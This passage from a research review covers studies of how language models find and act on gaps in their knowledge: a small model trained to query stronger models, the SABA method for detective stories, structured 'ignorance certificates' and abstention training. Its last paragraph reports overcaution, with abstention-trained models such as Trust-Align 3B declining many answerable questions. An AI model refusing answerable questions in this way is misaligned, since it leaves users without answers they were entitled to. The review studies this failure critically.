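The researchers then trained a model with four billion weights to ask stronger models questions. The stronger models saw only these questions, not the original problem, so the small model had to specify what it needed. On hard problems, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. At the points where the trained model chose to ask, asking raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking made almost no difference.

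These questions are better evidence that the model represents its gaps than "I don't know" is, because they specify what it lacks and it uses the replies in its next steps. When a small model instead consulted a stronger one once, before starting on the problem, the success rate was only 34.1%. This suggests that models discover what they lack partly by reasoning, as we would expect from the exclusivity claim. But the trained model could also ask several times and choose stronger helpers, which may explain some of its advantage.

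The trained model was about 30% cheaper to run than the original, even including the fees for outside help. But it depends on other models, which may be unavailable, unreliable, or unsuitable for private information.

One can also prompt a model to look for missing information without training it to do so. *Self-Awareness before Action* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABA, a method for solving detective stories. The model organizes the facts of the case, then lists missing premises, turns each into a question, and proposes a hypothesis to answer it. On the 11 hardest stories, DeepSeek-V3 named the right culprit 79.3% of the time with SABA and 40.7% with a direct prompt, at 9.2 times the cost. The best rival method scored 69.8%, but that is a difference of only about one story.

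When the researchers removed the step of listing gaps, along with other parts of the method, the model still named the right culprit 61.7% of the time. It solved fewer cases but did not stop reasoning. This result bears more directly on the necessity claim than most of the others because it shows what happens when a reasoner stops writing down what it lacks. A defender of the claim can reply that the model may still have represented the gaps internally. SABA also fills gaps with guesses, and the study did not measure whether the model would admit that a case was unsolvable.

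Training can also teach a model to describe gaps without making it much better at finding them. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a model trained to fill in a form when a question combines two fields, such as biology and economics. In the form, the model states what is missing, which concepts the answer requires, and what to search for. The trained model used the correct format 99.46% of the time. But its responses scored only 0.0436 out of 1 for word overlap with a list of relevant concepts, compared with 0.0421 for the original model. This is a tiny improvement, though word overlap is a crude measure of content.

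A model can also become too cautious. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions about Minecraft when given passages from the wiki, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and all three models declined many that other models got right. The training with the penalty for long chains had a much smaller downside, but its designers tested their models on questions from the same datasets they had used for training. Models that learn to abstain on one kind of question may abstain too often, or not often enough, on another.
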